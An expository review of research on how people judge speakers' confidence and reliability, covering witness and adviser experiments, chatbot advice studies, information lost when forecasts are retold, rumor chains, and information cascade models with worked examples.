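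A witness who is confidently wrong may still have had excellent grounds for the claim. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, tested whether listeners take this into account. Participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident who disagreed about which driver was at fault. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose whose account to believe. They repeated both judgments after learning whether the identification was correct, and again after learning how good a view or excuse the witnesses had.

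In the first experiment, with 108 participants, both witnesses had identified the wrong man. Participants then learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver, so anyone could have made the same mistake. In the second, with 109 participants, both witnesses had identified the right man. Camera footage then showed that he had kept his back turned, so neither witness could have seen his face.

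| Experiment | What participants had just learned | Confident witness | Hesitant witness | Share who believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The statements alone | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| First | Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| First | The passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Second | The statements alone | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Second | Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
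| Second | Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The confident witness who was wrong regained about four-fifths of the lost credibility once participants heard about the twin. In the 2008 experiment on which Pozzi and Mazzarella based theirs, a witness with a good excuse regained all of it. The confident witness who was right by luck ended up less credible than at the start, and less credible than the hesitant one. Participants therefore cared whether the witness had good grounds, not only whether the witness was right. They used confidence as a stand-in for evidence when they had no other information, and largely stopped doing so once they learned what the evidence was.

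The hesitant witness's rating stayed between 3.8 and 4.1 throughout. Hesitating made this witness slightly less convincing at first, but protected the witness's credibility when the bad news came. Participants didn't penalise the hesitant witness for being underconfident when the witness had been right.

The design may exaggerate how much grounds matter. Participants always learned about the witnesses' grounds last, so they may have given that information extra weight because it was the most recent. The setting was also a court, where people expect to hear about evidence. Most importantly, the researchers told participants directly how good the grounds were. A person who hears a confident claim at work or at dinner usually has to ask about the grounds, and may not think to.

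### Advisers whom nobody checks

In the witness experiments, participants considered a single imaginary case and had nothing at stake. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, rewarded people for using advice well and gave them several chances to learn about their adviser. The 184 participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, then suggested a weight, and participants could revise their guess. More accurate guesses improved their chances of winning $100.

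Some participants had an adviser who was about 95% sure each time, and others had one who was about 30% sure. In each group, some advisers were right about all of the first five photographs and the others were wrong about all five. Participants learned each person's true weight after revising their guess, so they could soon tell whether their adviser was accurate. Confidence helped accurate advisers, whose average credibility rating was 4.0 if they were confident and 3.7 if they weren't, but it hurt inaccurate ones, whose ratings were 2.2 and 2.8.

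The researchers also measured influence, which is how far participants moved towards the adviser's figure as a share of the distance to it. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 75% of the way. On average, participants moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards inaccurate ones. The adviser's confidence made no clear difference. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, suggest this was because each adviser was either always right or always wrong, so participants who had noticed this didn't need the stated confidence.

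In a second study, with 377 participants, Sah and her colleagues made the adviser's accuracy harder to discover. One group received free feedback on the adviser, a second received none, and a third could buy feedback. Without feedback, participants moved their estimates 93% of the way towards those of confident advisers and 60% of the way towards those of unconfident ones. The adviser's accuracy had no effect in this group, since participants couldn't detect it.

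Someone who knows only that one adviser is 95% sure and another 30% sure should follow the first more closely, so it would be unfair to call the participants gullible. They couldn't know that the researchers had made confidence useless as a guide. They also had some doubts, rating a confident, accurate adviser at 3.5 when they couldn't check the answers and at 4.4 when they could. But they followed the adviser's figures about as closely in both cases.

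Participants in the third group could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, when a good guess could earn up to two. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. If people presume that a confident adviser is calibrated, they have little reason to buy feedback, and they are then least likely to find out about the advisers who can mislead them most, those who are confident and wrong.

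Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% of the way towards unconfident ones. Among those who bought it, the adviser's confidence made no difference. This suggests that checking protects people from being swayed by confidence, but participants chose whether to check, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Sah and colleagues also tried to explain why people in a 2004 study by Price and Stone preferred an overconfident financial adviser even after seeing how the forecasts turned out. The two advisers always predicted the same direction for a share price, so both were right on 18 of 24 forecasts, but the overconfident one stated 15 percentage points more confidence. Whenever the share moved as predicted, the overconfident adviser seemed to have come closer to the truth. To notice the overconfidence, people had to compare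 the adviser's average confidence with the proportion of correct forecasts, which is much harder than noticing a single confident mistake.

### Learning who is right but not who is too sure

Even listeners who know how accurate a speaker's past predictions were may not allow for this when they judge her confidence. Stanciu and Fiser illustrate the correction with two classmates who both scored 70% on a maths test. One had been sure of scoring 100%, and the other had expected 60%. On a new problem, the first says she is 90% sure of solving it and the second says 70%. A listener who allows for their past errors should put their chances at about 60% and 80%, and ask the less confident classmate for help.

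In Stanciu and Fiser's experiment, 60 people watched two fictitious players guess 120 times which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. They saw how sure each player was and then the right answer. Next, they placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures, using only the players' advice, which always conflicted. In the key comparisons, the two players had been right equally often, but one was well calibrated and the other was too sure or not sure enough. To bet well, participants had to allow for a difference of about 15 points in how the two players used the confidence scale.

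When one player was overconfident, participants on average made no allowance for it, although individuals varied widely. When one was underconfident, they adjusted by about four points in the wrong direction, favouring the player who had sounded surer. But when one player was more accurate and both sounded equally sure, participants adjusted by about 13 of the 15 points they should have, so they had been paying attention to who was right more often.

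Participants also copied the confidence of whichever player they followed and almost ignored the other player. Suppose one adviser is 80% sure of "left" and another, who judged separately, is 70% sure of "right". If both are well calibrated, the chance that "left" is correct is only about 63%. Someone who follows the first adviser and feels 80% sure has ignored the disagreement, much as people in earlier quiz experiments ignored the reasons they had written down against their own answers. Stanciu and Fiser suggest that overconfidence could grow in this way as people pass information on. The study had only 60 participants and its confidence scale used words without numbers, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

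### Children spot unjustified confidence first

Children seem to learn that confidence can be unjustified some years before they learn that doubt can be justified. In *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020) showed children videos of two women naming the animals pictured inside closed boxes. In the first experiment, with 502 children aged 3 to 12, one woman sounded sure and the other hesitated. Some children saw both women look inside the boxes first, and others saw that neither did. Later, both women confidently gave different names for unfamiliar animals, and the children chose whose name to accept or whom to ask.

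Five- and six-year-olds chose the confident woman 57% of the time when both women had looked, and 48% when neither had. For three- and four-year-olds, the figures were 53% and 51%, a difference that chance could explain. But when neither woman had looked, the researchers also told the children that both answers were wrong, so the older children may have been reacting to the mistakes as well as to the women not having looked.

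The second experiment avoids this problem, because nobody told the children which answers were right. Both women sounded sure, but only one had looked. Children aged four to eight preferred to learn new names from the woman who had looked, though only 58% of the time, and 73% said she was smarter. In the third experiment, both women hesitated, and only one had looked. A listener who understands calibration should prefer the woman who hadn't looked, because only her hesitation was justified. Children aged five to eight showed no preference. They may not have understood that doubt can be justified, or they may have understood it but also had a competing habit of trusting whoever has looked.

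Birch and colleagues describe two other studies that fit this order of development. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil asked children which of two people was the better expert. When asked how many leaves there are on all the trees in the world, one person had given an exact 15-digit number and the other had said that nobody could know. Only children older than nine chose the second person. In a study by Tenney and others, adults stopped favouring a confident witness after learning that she had been sure of something false, but five- and six-year-olds didn't. Adults under extra mental load judged as the children did. So even people who know that confidence can be misplaced may fail to use that knowledge when they are busy or distracted.

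### Chatbots as advisers

People increasingly ask chatbots for advice, and many chatbots answer in fluent, assured prose whether or not they are right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how far people learn to discount advice from a bad chatbot. In their largest experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then received advice on five of them from an assistant running on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four of the five questions, it always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with the others.

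The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had been told the correct answer after each of the first four questions. Among them, 67% gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been right before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. These students did not trust the assistant any less after it had argued for four wrong answers.

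The 67% isn't much of a success for the students either. They learned from feedback to trust an assistant with a good record, which made them easier to mislead when it argued for something false. A listener who goes by track record alone will sometimes make this mistake. The students had four earlier answers to judge by and no warning that the assistant's fifth would be different.

The same experiment suggests that sounding certain isn't enough to persuade people who are already sure. Some students had no conversation and saw only a message that said, without hedging, "The correct answer is", followed by the assistant's answer. On the final question, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Most of the persuasion seems to have come from explanations or the back-and-forth of a conversation. But the researchers didn't vary how confident the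 assistant sounded during conversations, so the experiment can't show how much its confidence contributed.

In an earlier experiment with 123 students, Jones and colleagues ended with a question that each student had been unsure about. After the students discussed it with the assistant, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Their accuracy could hardly have improved, since the assistant always disagreed with them and was right only about half the time, but they had no good reason to become so much more confident. These students did get feedback after every question, and those whose assistant had been wrong all four times noticed that it was often wrong. Even so, 61% of them took its advice on the last question.

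Even without a track record to go by, students could sometimes tell truth from falsehood. In the first conversation of this experiment and of a second one without feedback, assistants that disagreed with students persuaded 84% of them when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for something false. These conversations were about questions on which students had felt confident. On the questions they had been least sure about, arguing for the truth gave assistants no such advantage. So people can sometimes judge an argument by its content, but they often ask for advice because they know too little to do that.

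To measure the effect of confident wording alone, researchers have to keep the content the same. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this with AI explanations of moral judgements. Each of 800 people saw a picture with a short text and read an explanation of why the behaviour described was or wasn't acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers worded them tentatively ("might", "perhaps"), neutrally ("likely") or confidently ("definitely", "without doubt").

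Confident wording made people less likely to report an error in the reasoning, but it didn't make them agree with the judgement more or say they trusted the system more. If 50% of readers reported an error in neutrally worded explanations, the estimated effect implies that about 38% would do so when the wording was confident. Like the people who bought less feedback on confident advisers, these readers seem to have checked confident claims less closely. But the estimate combines sound and flawed explanations, and about 15% of people who read a sound explanation also reported an error in it. Confident wording may therefore have made people more reluctant to report errors in general, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

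Participants in this study rated their trust in the AI system to make similar judgements below the midpoint, averaging 3.2 out of 7 after sound explanations and between 2.2 and 2.9 after flawed ones. They already had moral opinions, so a few firm adverbs were unlikely to persuade them. The students in the other study trusted AI readily when answering physics and logic questions that many found hard. In a final experiment with feedback, Jones and colleagues found that students took a chatbot's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time.

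### Outside the laboratory

Listeners in these experiments were best at separating confidence from evidence when someone promptly told them whether the speaker was right, or what the speaker could have known. In ordinary life, people get this information about some speakers, such as weather forecasters, but rarely about others. Sah and colleagues point out that political candidates and management consultants often make predictions that are too vague, too conditional or too distant to check. A retiree who follows a financial planner's advice on spending may wait 20 years to learn how it turned out, and even then can't easily tell bad advice from bad luck.

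Because the researchers assigned confidence without regard to accuracy, their experiments can overstate how much harm comes from trusting confident speakers. Outside the laboratory, people who sound surer often know more, as the better-informed students did in Pulford's pairs. Listeners who always follow confident speakers will sometimes be misled, but they might do worse if they ignored confidence altogether. None of these experiments measures whether relying on confidence does more good than harm across the claims people hear in a normal week.

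The experiments may also understate the harm, because fictional advisers have nothing to gain. Many real advisers earn money when people take their advice, whether or not it is accurate, so they have a reason to hide their doubts. Stanciu and Fiser cite a 2021 study in which people competing for influence gained it by misstating their confidence. If enough speakers do this, those who know more no longer sound surer than the rest, and the heuristic stops being useful.

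Most participants also met their speaker only once. People who know each other can ask how a colleague knows something, get a second opinion, or remember that the colleague was certain last year and wrong. A speaker who expects to meet the same listeners again may hedge to avoid embarrassment. These habits could correct much of the error in a single encounter, but the people who watched two players make 120 guesses each still didn't learn to discount the overconfident one. Long acquaintance may mainly teach listeners which speakers are usually right, without helping them judge how sure to be of what those speakers say.

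## Experiments on what is lost when a claim is retold

Most listeners in these experiments heard or read the speaker's own words. But people learn much of what they know about money, health or politics from someone who paraphrases what they heard elsewhere. Listeners can then judge the original speaker only from what the paraphrase includes.

### Passing on a forecast

In online experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Graeber and colleagues studied what people leave out when they retell a claim. On the day the work began, they registered a prediction in *Lost in Transmission* (2023) that retelling would distort information about a claim's reliability more than the claim itself.

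In the main experiment, 540 Americans each heard two forecasts, one about house prices in a city and one about a retailer's revenue. The researchers hid the names, New York and Walmart, so that participants would have no strong opinions and couldn't look anything up. Each forecast lasted about a minute and included arguments for its conclusion.

The researchers varied the *level* of each forecast, meaning whether the speaker predicted a rise or a fall, and its *reliability*, meaning how much reason the recording gave people to trust the speaker. In some pairs of recordings, one speaker was fluent, cited respectable sources and mentioned relevant credentials, while the other stumbled, cited poor sources and admitted to having no expertise. In other pairs, the recordings differed only in words such as "definitely" or "possibly" and in how confident the speakers said they were.

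Participants then recorded their own version of each forecast. One in ten could win $20, and their chance was higher if their retelling changed listeners' beliefs about as much as the original did, which gave them a reason to be faithful rather than exaggerate. Another 1,510 people heard either originals or retellings, and knew which.

The retellings averaged 114 words, about half the length of the originals. Two people and a language model checked what each one contained. Depending on the checker, 87% to 95% of retellings conveyed the level, but only 30% to 45% conveyed anything about reliability. Retellers who spoke longer mostly added more of the forecaster's arguments. One began, "The price of a home will continue to rise throughout the next year," and went on to mortgage rates, building permits and the cost of materials, without indicating how sure the forecaster had been.

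### How much listeners missed

Leaving out a phrase does no harm if listeners can infer its meaning from the rest of the message, so the researchers measured loss by what listeners believed. They asked listeners what the original forecaster had predicted and how likely that person's forecasts were to be roughly correct.

Among people who heard the originals, those who heard a forecast of a rise and those who heard a forecast of a fall gave answers about the prediction that were 1.37 standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary.) Among people who heard retellings, the gap was 0.88. The share of the difference that disappeared is

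(1.37 − 0.88) ÷ 1.37, or about 36%.

For reliability, the gap between strong and weak versions shrank from 1.18 standard deviations to 0.12, a loss of about 90%. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the two losses, 34% and 91%. Strong and weak originals were about 30 points apart on the listeners' 0-to-100 scale, while their retellings were only about 3 points apart.

After a retelling, doubtful forecasts seemed more reliable and well-supported ones seemed less reliable, by similar amounts, so average trust did not rise. Listeners weren't especially gullible, since someone who hears a forecast without being told its source can do little better than assume it is of ordinary quality. They also didn't treat the reteller's pauses and "ums" as a sign that the original forecaster was unreliable.

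The researchers also asked listeners for their own forecasts before and after each recording. Listeners who heard originals changed their forecasts about twice as much after a strong version as after a weak one, while those who heard retellings changed them by about the same amount after either. This was mostly because strong forecasts lost about half their influence when retold. Weak ones kept about as much influence as before, because they became more credible but their predictions became less clear, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In this experiment, retelling removed the advantage that better-supported forecasts had over doubtful ones, without making the doubtful ones more persuasive than before.

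Mentioning a claim's reliability was often not enough to preserve that information. A single "probably" conveys less doubt than a minute of hesitation and bad sources. Even when everyone who checked a retelling agreed that it conveyed something about reliability, about 70% of the difference between strong and weak versions disappeared.

Stating confidence as a number didn't help either. In another version, the forecaster predicted, for example, an 8% fall and claimed to be 90% or 10% confident. About 45% of retellers repeated the predicted figure, but only 25% repeated the confidence figure.

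The table shows the losses that Graeber and colleagues found in each version of the experiment.

| Version | Loss of level | Loss of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 36% | 90% |
| Forecasts with numbers | 13% | 89% |
| Pay for conveying the whole content | 32% | 73% |
| Pay for conveying level and reliability equally | 40% | 65% |
| The same pay, with a reminder on screen | 53% | 39% |

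Graeber and colleagues have changed how they summarise the ratio between the two losses. In the August 2025 version of their paper, they wrote that retelling loses reliability "about three times" as much as level. In the newest version, a University of Zurich working paper from February 2026, they put it at "more than twice" across various ways of paying retellers. The more cautious wording suits results that depend so much on the instructions. The ratio was about 2.5 in the main experiment but only 1.6 when the researchers told retellers that level and reliability counted equally.

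The 2026 version also reports that the loss makes listeners' later decisions substantially less efficient. In an experiment registered as *Transmission* (2026), the researchers planned to have 1,200 listeners divide $100 among three investments whose payouts would depend on a company's earnings. A listener who can't tell a guess from a solid forecast will tend to put too much money on the guess and too little on the forecast.

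### Why retellers left reliability out

Retellers' answers suggest that they thought reliability mattered. When the researchers asked how much each kind of information would improve the chance of a bonus, retellers gave average ratings of 71% for level and 68% for reliability. Even those who had left reliability out rated it at 66%. Paying people explicitly to convey both reduced the loss of information about reliability, but most of the loss remained.

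They might instead have found reliability harder to put into words. To test this, the researchers let 97 people choose whether their bonus would depend on how well they conveyed the level or the reliability. Reliability was chosen by 62%, and on average participants rated it slightly easier to convey, both before and after recording. Nearly everyone conveyed the one they had chosen.

Retellers had not forgotten how reliable the forecasts were either. After recording their retellings, they judged strong and weak forecasts to differ in reliability as much as people who had just heard the originals did. They remembered the level a little less well. When the researchers compared listeners with the retellers themselves, instead of with people who had heard the originals, the loss of level was only 7%, but the loss of reliability was still 87%. So most of the loss of level seems to have occurred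 before retellers spoke, because they had misunderstood or forgotten part of the forecast. Almost all the loss of reliability occurred when they spoke, because they knew how far to trust the forecast but didn't mention it.

The researchers concluded that reliability didn't come to mind while people were busy talking. They tested this with 244 new retellers and 1,010 listeners. The retellers answered extra questions that checked whether they understood what to convey, and before each recording they had to tick both "level" and "reliability" on a list. While they spoke, they saw a reminder in large red letters that their bonus depended equally on both. Nearly 80% now mentioned reliability, and the gap between the two kinds of loss disappeared.

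The reminder reduced the loss of reliability from 65% to 39%, but the loss of level rose from 40% to 53%, perhaps because talk about reliability replaced other details. The gap between the two losses would have closed even if the loss of level had stayed at 40%. The reminder also worked better for doubts than for reasons to trust a forecast. Listeners found weak forecasts as unreliable in the retelling as in the original, but they still trusted strong forecasts less in the retelling. They again changed their own forecasts less than half as much after a weak forecast as after a strong one, but the changes were smaller overall. A reminder like this can stop people from treating a guess as seriously as a solid forecast, but it can also leave them less informed about what the forecaster predicted.

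The experiment is good evidence that reliability doesn't come to mind, but it doesn't isolate that cause. The researchers ran it two months after the experiment they compared it with, instead of assigning people at random to see the reminder or not. They also added the comprehension questions, the list and the red text together. Some earlier retellers may not have understood the terms, since 31% said they had not conveyed the level when almost all of them had. The extra questions may have helped people like them by explaining the task rather than by reminding them about reliability.

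### What people ask for in conversation

Reliability might not come to mind because people so rarely ask about it. Graeber and colleagues searched for such questions in 1,251 recordings of everyday British conversation from the British National Corpus. A language model found 70,974 questions, of which 102 explicitly asked how certain or reliable the answer was. Of all the questions, 19,863 concerned things the other person could know only second-hand, such as the weather forecast or the news, and two of those asked about reliability.

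Philosophers who debate the rules of assertion treat "How do you know?" and "Are you sure?" as ordinary replies to a plain statement. If the count of 102 in about 800,000 lines of conversation is right, people seldom give either reply. But that count seems very low, and the model may have missed some such short questions.

People can also prompt each other indirectly, by using words such as "maybe" in a question. About a quarter of the questions contained such a word or phrase. Answers to these questions indicated reliability about 38% of the time, compared with 27% for other questions. This may be partly because people hedge more, in both questions and answers, when the subject is uncertain. The main experiment avoids that problem because the researchers assigned recordings at random. Retellings clearly conveyed reliability 13% of the time when the reteller's other recording had no words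 about certainty, and about 24% of the time when it had some, even though those words concerned a different forecast.

The researchers found a similar pattern on the American news channels CNN, Fox and MSNBC between 2010 and 2024. They compared how much the channels talked about uncertainty in economic segments with a newspaper-based index of economic uncertainty. The two matched more closely on days after a channel had talked about uncertainty more than usual. The effect was small, with an extra rise in uncertain language on those days of about 0.03 standard deviations when the newspaper index was one standard deviation higher. The measure is also only loosely related to retelling. A reporter can be quite sure that the economy is unpredictable, so talking about economic uncertainty doesn't necessarily convey how far to trust a claim.

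Expressions of doubt may also get lost because they are hard to tell apart in memory. People support a forecast with particular details, such as a fall in building permits, but they express doubt with stock phrases like "I'm not so sure". In the British conversations, phrases about reliability were about 40% more similar in meaning to one another than statements of fact or opinion were. Psychologists have found that a memory is harder to retrieve when it resembles many others. That makes the explanation plausible, but the researchers didn't test whether people are more likely to retell distinctive doubts. One reteller did remember that a forecaster had picked up ideas from "random guys" in a bar, but forgot most of the forecast.

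### Longer chains

After one retelling, listeners could barely tell strong forecasts from weak ones, so further retellings could make this only slightly worse. Experiments with longer chains of retellings show what happens to the rest of a message.

The best-known early studies appear in Gordon Allport and Leo Postman's *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). One person looked at a picture and described it from memory to a second, who described it to a third, and so on. According to Psychology Wiki, about 70% of the details disappeared in the first five or six retellings. That is about a fifth of the remaining details each time, if each person dropped the same share. Allport and Postman called this shortening *levelling*. They used *sharpening* for the way a few details came to dominate the story, and *assimilation* for the way the story shifted to fit what people already expected.

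Macmillan's *Spreading Rumors* describes a well-known example of assimilation. A white man held a razor in one picture, but as people retold the scene, he eventually became Black, in line with a racial stereotype. The caption describes this as a change in people's memories, but a chain of spoken descriptions can't show that by itself. The economic forecasts show that people can remember something and still leave it out, so a retelling is not a reliable record of what the reteller remembers.

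*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) measured the content of a message and people's opinions as the message passed from person to person. The experiment had 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. That person then discussed triclosan freely with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

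In a typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Only 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People along the chain also introduced seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Different chains kept different information. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, and by the tenth conversation this rose to 87%.

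The overall impression of danger lasted better than the facts. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. People who thought triclosan riskier tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was only 0.25. Listeners then moved their opinion about 45% of the way towards the slant of what they heard. On a scale from 0 (no risk) to 1, someone who began at 0.5 and heard a conversation in which 80% of the judgements were negative would move to about 0.64. That person would then pass on a somewhat more alarming account than they would have given before.

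Grigorian and Ngoh (2022), in *Playing the Broken Phone Game*, describe research in which news also became more negative as people retold it. But the triclosan experiment can't show whether bad news generally survives better, because participants were already somewhat worried about triclosan on average. They may have been moving the message towards what they believed. Moussaïd and colleagues explored this possibility with computer simulations in which each person slightly altered the message to suit their opinion. When everyone in a simulated chain began with the same leaning, even a neutral message usually took on that leaning, and opinions became more extreme. When people began with different opinions, as in the real chains, their final opinions varied widely.

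Retellers' existing opinions may explain why retelling pulled people's beliefs about the economic forecasts towards the middle but made the conversations about triclosan more one-sided. Retellers had little reason to favour a rise or a fall in an unnamed city's house prices, so their mistakes mostly blurred the forecast. People who already have an opinion about a chemical tend to alter the message in the same direction, and the changes add up.

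The chains don't show whether doubts disappear faster than claims over many retellings. Moussaïd and colleagues found no kind of information that disappeared significantly faster than the rest, but they weren't testing doubts against claims, and with only 15 chains they could have missed a moderate difference.

### Gossip and online sharing

The researchers paid people to retell the economic forecasts accurately to strangers, and required them to pass on whatever they heard. These conditions are usually absent from gossip, which Fonseca and Peters (2018) describe as talk about what other people do and what they are like. The listener often knows the speaker, and may know the source as well. Someone who knows that Dan exaggerates can learn a lot about a claim's reliability from hearing "Dan told me." A friend can also ask how the speaker knows, which isn't possible with a recording. But a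 person who wants to entertain or to damage a rival may leave out doubts on purpose. The experiment therefore can't show whether gossip loses more or less reliability information than paid retelling.

The experiment also can't show which claims people would have chosen to repeat. If people keep quiet about forecasts they distrust, the claims that circulate will be better supported than the ones in the experiment. If people prefer surprising claims, the ones that circulate could be less well supported. In December 2025 the researchers ran a further experiment, registered as *Endogenous Transmission* (2026), in which 300 people could decide whether to record a message. Retellers still earned money when their listener invested well, which is not why most people repeat things.

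Many people share a claim online by reposting it, which copies the original wording, including any doubts. They may still mislead others by choosing an overconfident post, or by sharing an article whose caveats come after the headline, but not because they failed to think of a caveat while speaking. Even people who write their own summary have more time than someone recording a voice message, and can look back at the source.

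The experiment is closer to situations in which people have a duty to pass on information accurately, such as when a doctor hands over patients at the end of a shift. Graeber and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that doctors are especially likely to leave out how certain they are of a diagnosis. But the doctor taking over can usually read the patient's notes and ask questions, so even these handovers may lose less information than the recordings did.

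## Models of copied belief, and laboratory tests of them

People who hear a claim second-hand can judge the reteller's words, but people often see only what others decided, such as which drug colleagues prescribe or which restaurant is full. Economists have modelled how people learn from such decisions without seeing the reasons for them. In these models, a large group can settle on the wrong answer even though everyone reasons correctly and the members together hold enough evidence to find the right one.

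### Fifty doctors and two clues

An *information cascade* is a run of people who copy earlier choices and so add no new evidence. It starts when the earlier choices outweigh what the next person knows privately. Two papers introduced the idea independently. Banerjee (1992) called it herding in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) gave it its current name in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

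Suppose fifty doctors decide, one after another, which of two equally promising drugs works better. Each has a private clue from their own patients, and these clues point to the better drug two times in three. The doctors see what their predecessors prescribed but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue.

Ruth chooses first and has only her own clue. It favours drug A, so she prescribes A. Sam can infer her clue from her choice. If his clue also favours A, he prescribes A. If it favours B, the two clues cancel out, and he follows his own by prescribing B. His choice therefore reveals his clue too.

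Suppose the first two doctors both prescribe A. A clue in favour of A doubles the odds that A is better (2/3 ÷ 1/3), so two such clues make the odds 4 to 1, or 80%. Tara's clue favours B, which halves the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, so she still prescribes A. She would also have prescribed A if her clue had favoured it, so nobody can learn her clue from her choice. The fourth doctor is therefore in the same position as Tara and also copies, as do the other 46.

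If Ruth and Sam had disagreed, their clues would have cancelled out, and Tara would have had only her own clue to go on. Doctors start copying once one drug leads the other by two choices. On average, this happens after fewer than four doctors have chosen, and in 98% of such queues it happens within the first ten.

Cascades start when two clues in a row agree after the earlier ones have cancelled out. Both clues are right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so one cascade in five is on the wrong drug. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of this work, give the general formula. If each clue is right with probability *p*, the chance that a cascade is right is

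*p*² ÷ (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

If the fifty doctors had compared their clues and gone with the majority, they would have chosen the wrong drug less than 1% of the time. The outcome of a cascade also depends on the order in which people choose. If the first four clues favour A, A, B and B, everyone prescribes A, but the same clues in reverse order lead everyone to prescribe B.

Banerjee gives a more extreme example, which he credits to an anonymous referee. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B, and general opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have a private clue that B is better, but the one person with a clue for A happens to choose first. The next person's clue cancels out that choice, so she goes by general opinion and picks A, as does everyone after her. The example shows that a group can ignore nearly all its evidence, but it relies on a very unlucky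 start.

### How sure an observer should be

Nobody in these models is overconfident. An observer who watches the doctors and understands the situation should be 80% sure of drug A after Sam's choice and still 80% sure after the fiftieth, because the other 48 choices add no information. That confidence is calibrated, since one cascade in five is wrong. Tara, who also knows her own clue, should be 67% sure of A if her clue favours B and 89% sure if it favours A.

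False certainty comes from counting the copies as independent evidence. An observer who treats ten choices as ten separate clues will put the odds at 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. After fifty choices, the odds reach 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a quadrillion to one. The doctors behave the same way in both cases, so the error lies entirely in how the observer interprets their agreement.

An observer who counts correctly will also change their mind more easily. If someone publishes a small trial that favours drug B and is worth about as much as one doctor's clue, the odds for A fall from 4:1 to 2:1. A doctor whose own clue also favours B now finds the evidence evenly balanced and prescribes B, so the copying can stop. An observer who started with odds of a quadrillion to one would still be almost certain of A after the trial.

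Cascades are fragile for this reason, and Bikhchandani and colleagues used them in 1992 to explain why fashions and customs sometimes collapse suddenly. Cascades are a poor explanation for beliefs that groups defend stubbornly. Double counting would make a group's beliefs harder to change, as would punishing people who disagree.

### What the model needs in order to work

The figure of one in five depends on what undecided people do. In the 1992 paper, they toss a coin. Sam may then have prescribed A only because his coin landed that way, so a cascade can start on less evidence, and two in seven cascades are wrong.

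A more important assumption is that people see only one another's choices. If each doctor announced how likely she thought it was that A was better, Tara would say 67%. Everyone would know that her clue had favoured B, since otherwise she would have said 89%. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, when people can choose from a continuous range and vary their choice with even small changes in belief, cascades don't form, and those late in the queue learn the truth almost perfectly. When people have a limited set of options, a cascade always starts eventually, and it may be wrong. People who pass on "A is better" without saying how sure they are reduce a degree of belief to a yes or no, as the model assumes.

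Wrong cascades also need private clues of limited strength. If a few doctors might have overwhelming evidence, one of them will eventually ignore the crowd and correct it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Smith and Sørensen (2000) that, with two possible answers and two choices, a group is sure to learn the truth in the end only if there is no upper limit on how strong a clue can be. If there is a limit, others can never get more evidence from everyone's choices than they would from two clues of the maximum strength.

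Overconfidence can help a group in this setting. If Tara trusts her own clue too much, she prescribes B. Her chance of being right is then 33%, instead of the 67% she would have had by copying, but everyone after her has a third clue to use. An earlier draft of the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by Bernardo and Welch (2001) in which occasional overconfident entrepreneurs improve the decisions of those who follow. In the draft's own example, everyone else knows how good the overconfident person's clue really is. But in the experiment with two players and 120 guesses, participants did not learn to discount the overconfident player, so real groups may gain less from overconfident members.

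### Cascades in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the theory with urns. In the main design, one urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and a second urn held the reverse, so a single ball pointed to the right urn two times in three. Each participant saw one ball privately, announced in turn which urn they thought the researchers were using, and earned money for a correct answer. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the theory predicted them, and participants in a cascade named the same urn as others had, even when their own ball pointed to the other one.

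That is good evidence that people will set aside what they have seen when it is rational to do so. It is weaker evidence that they reason as the model assumes, because someone who just goes with the majority would often make the same announcement. The announcements also don't show whether people late in the queue felt 80% or 99% sure, which we would need to know to judge whether they were falsely certain. The queues were short, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether copying would continue through fifty people.

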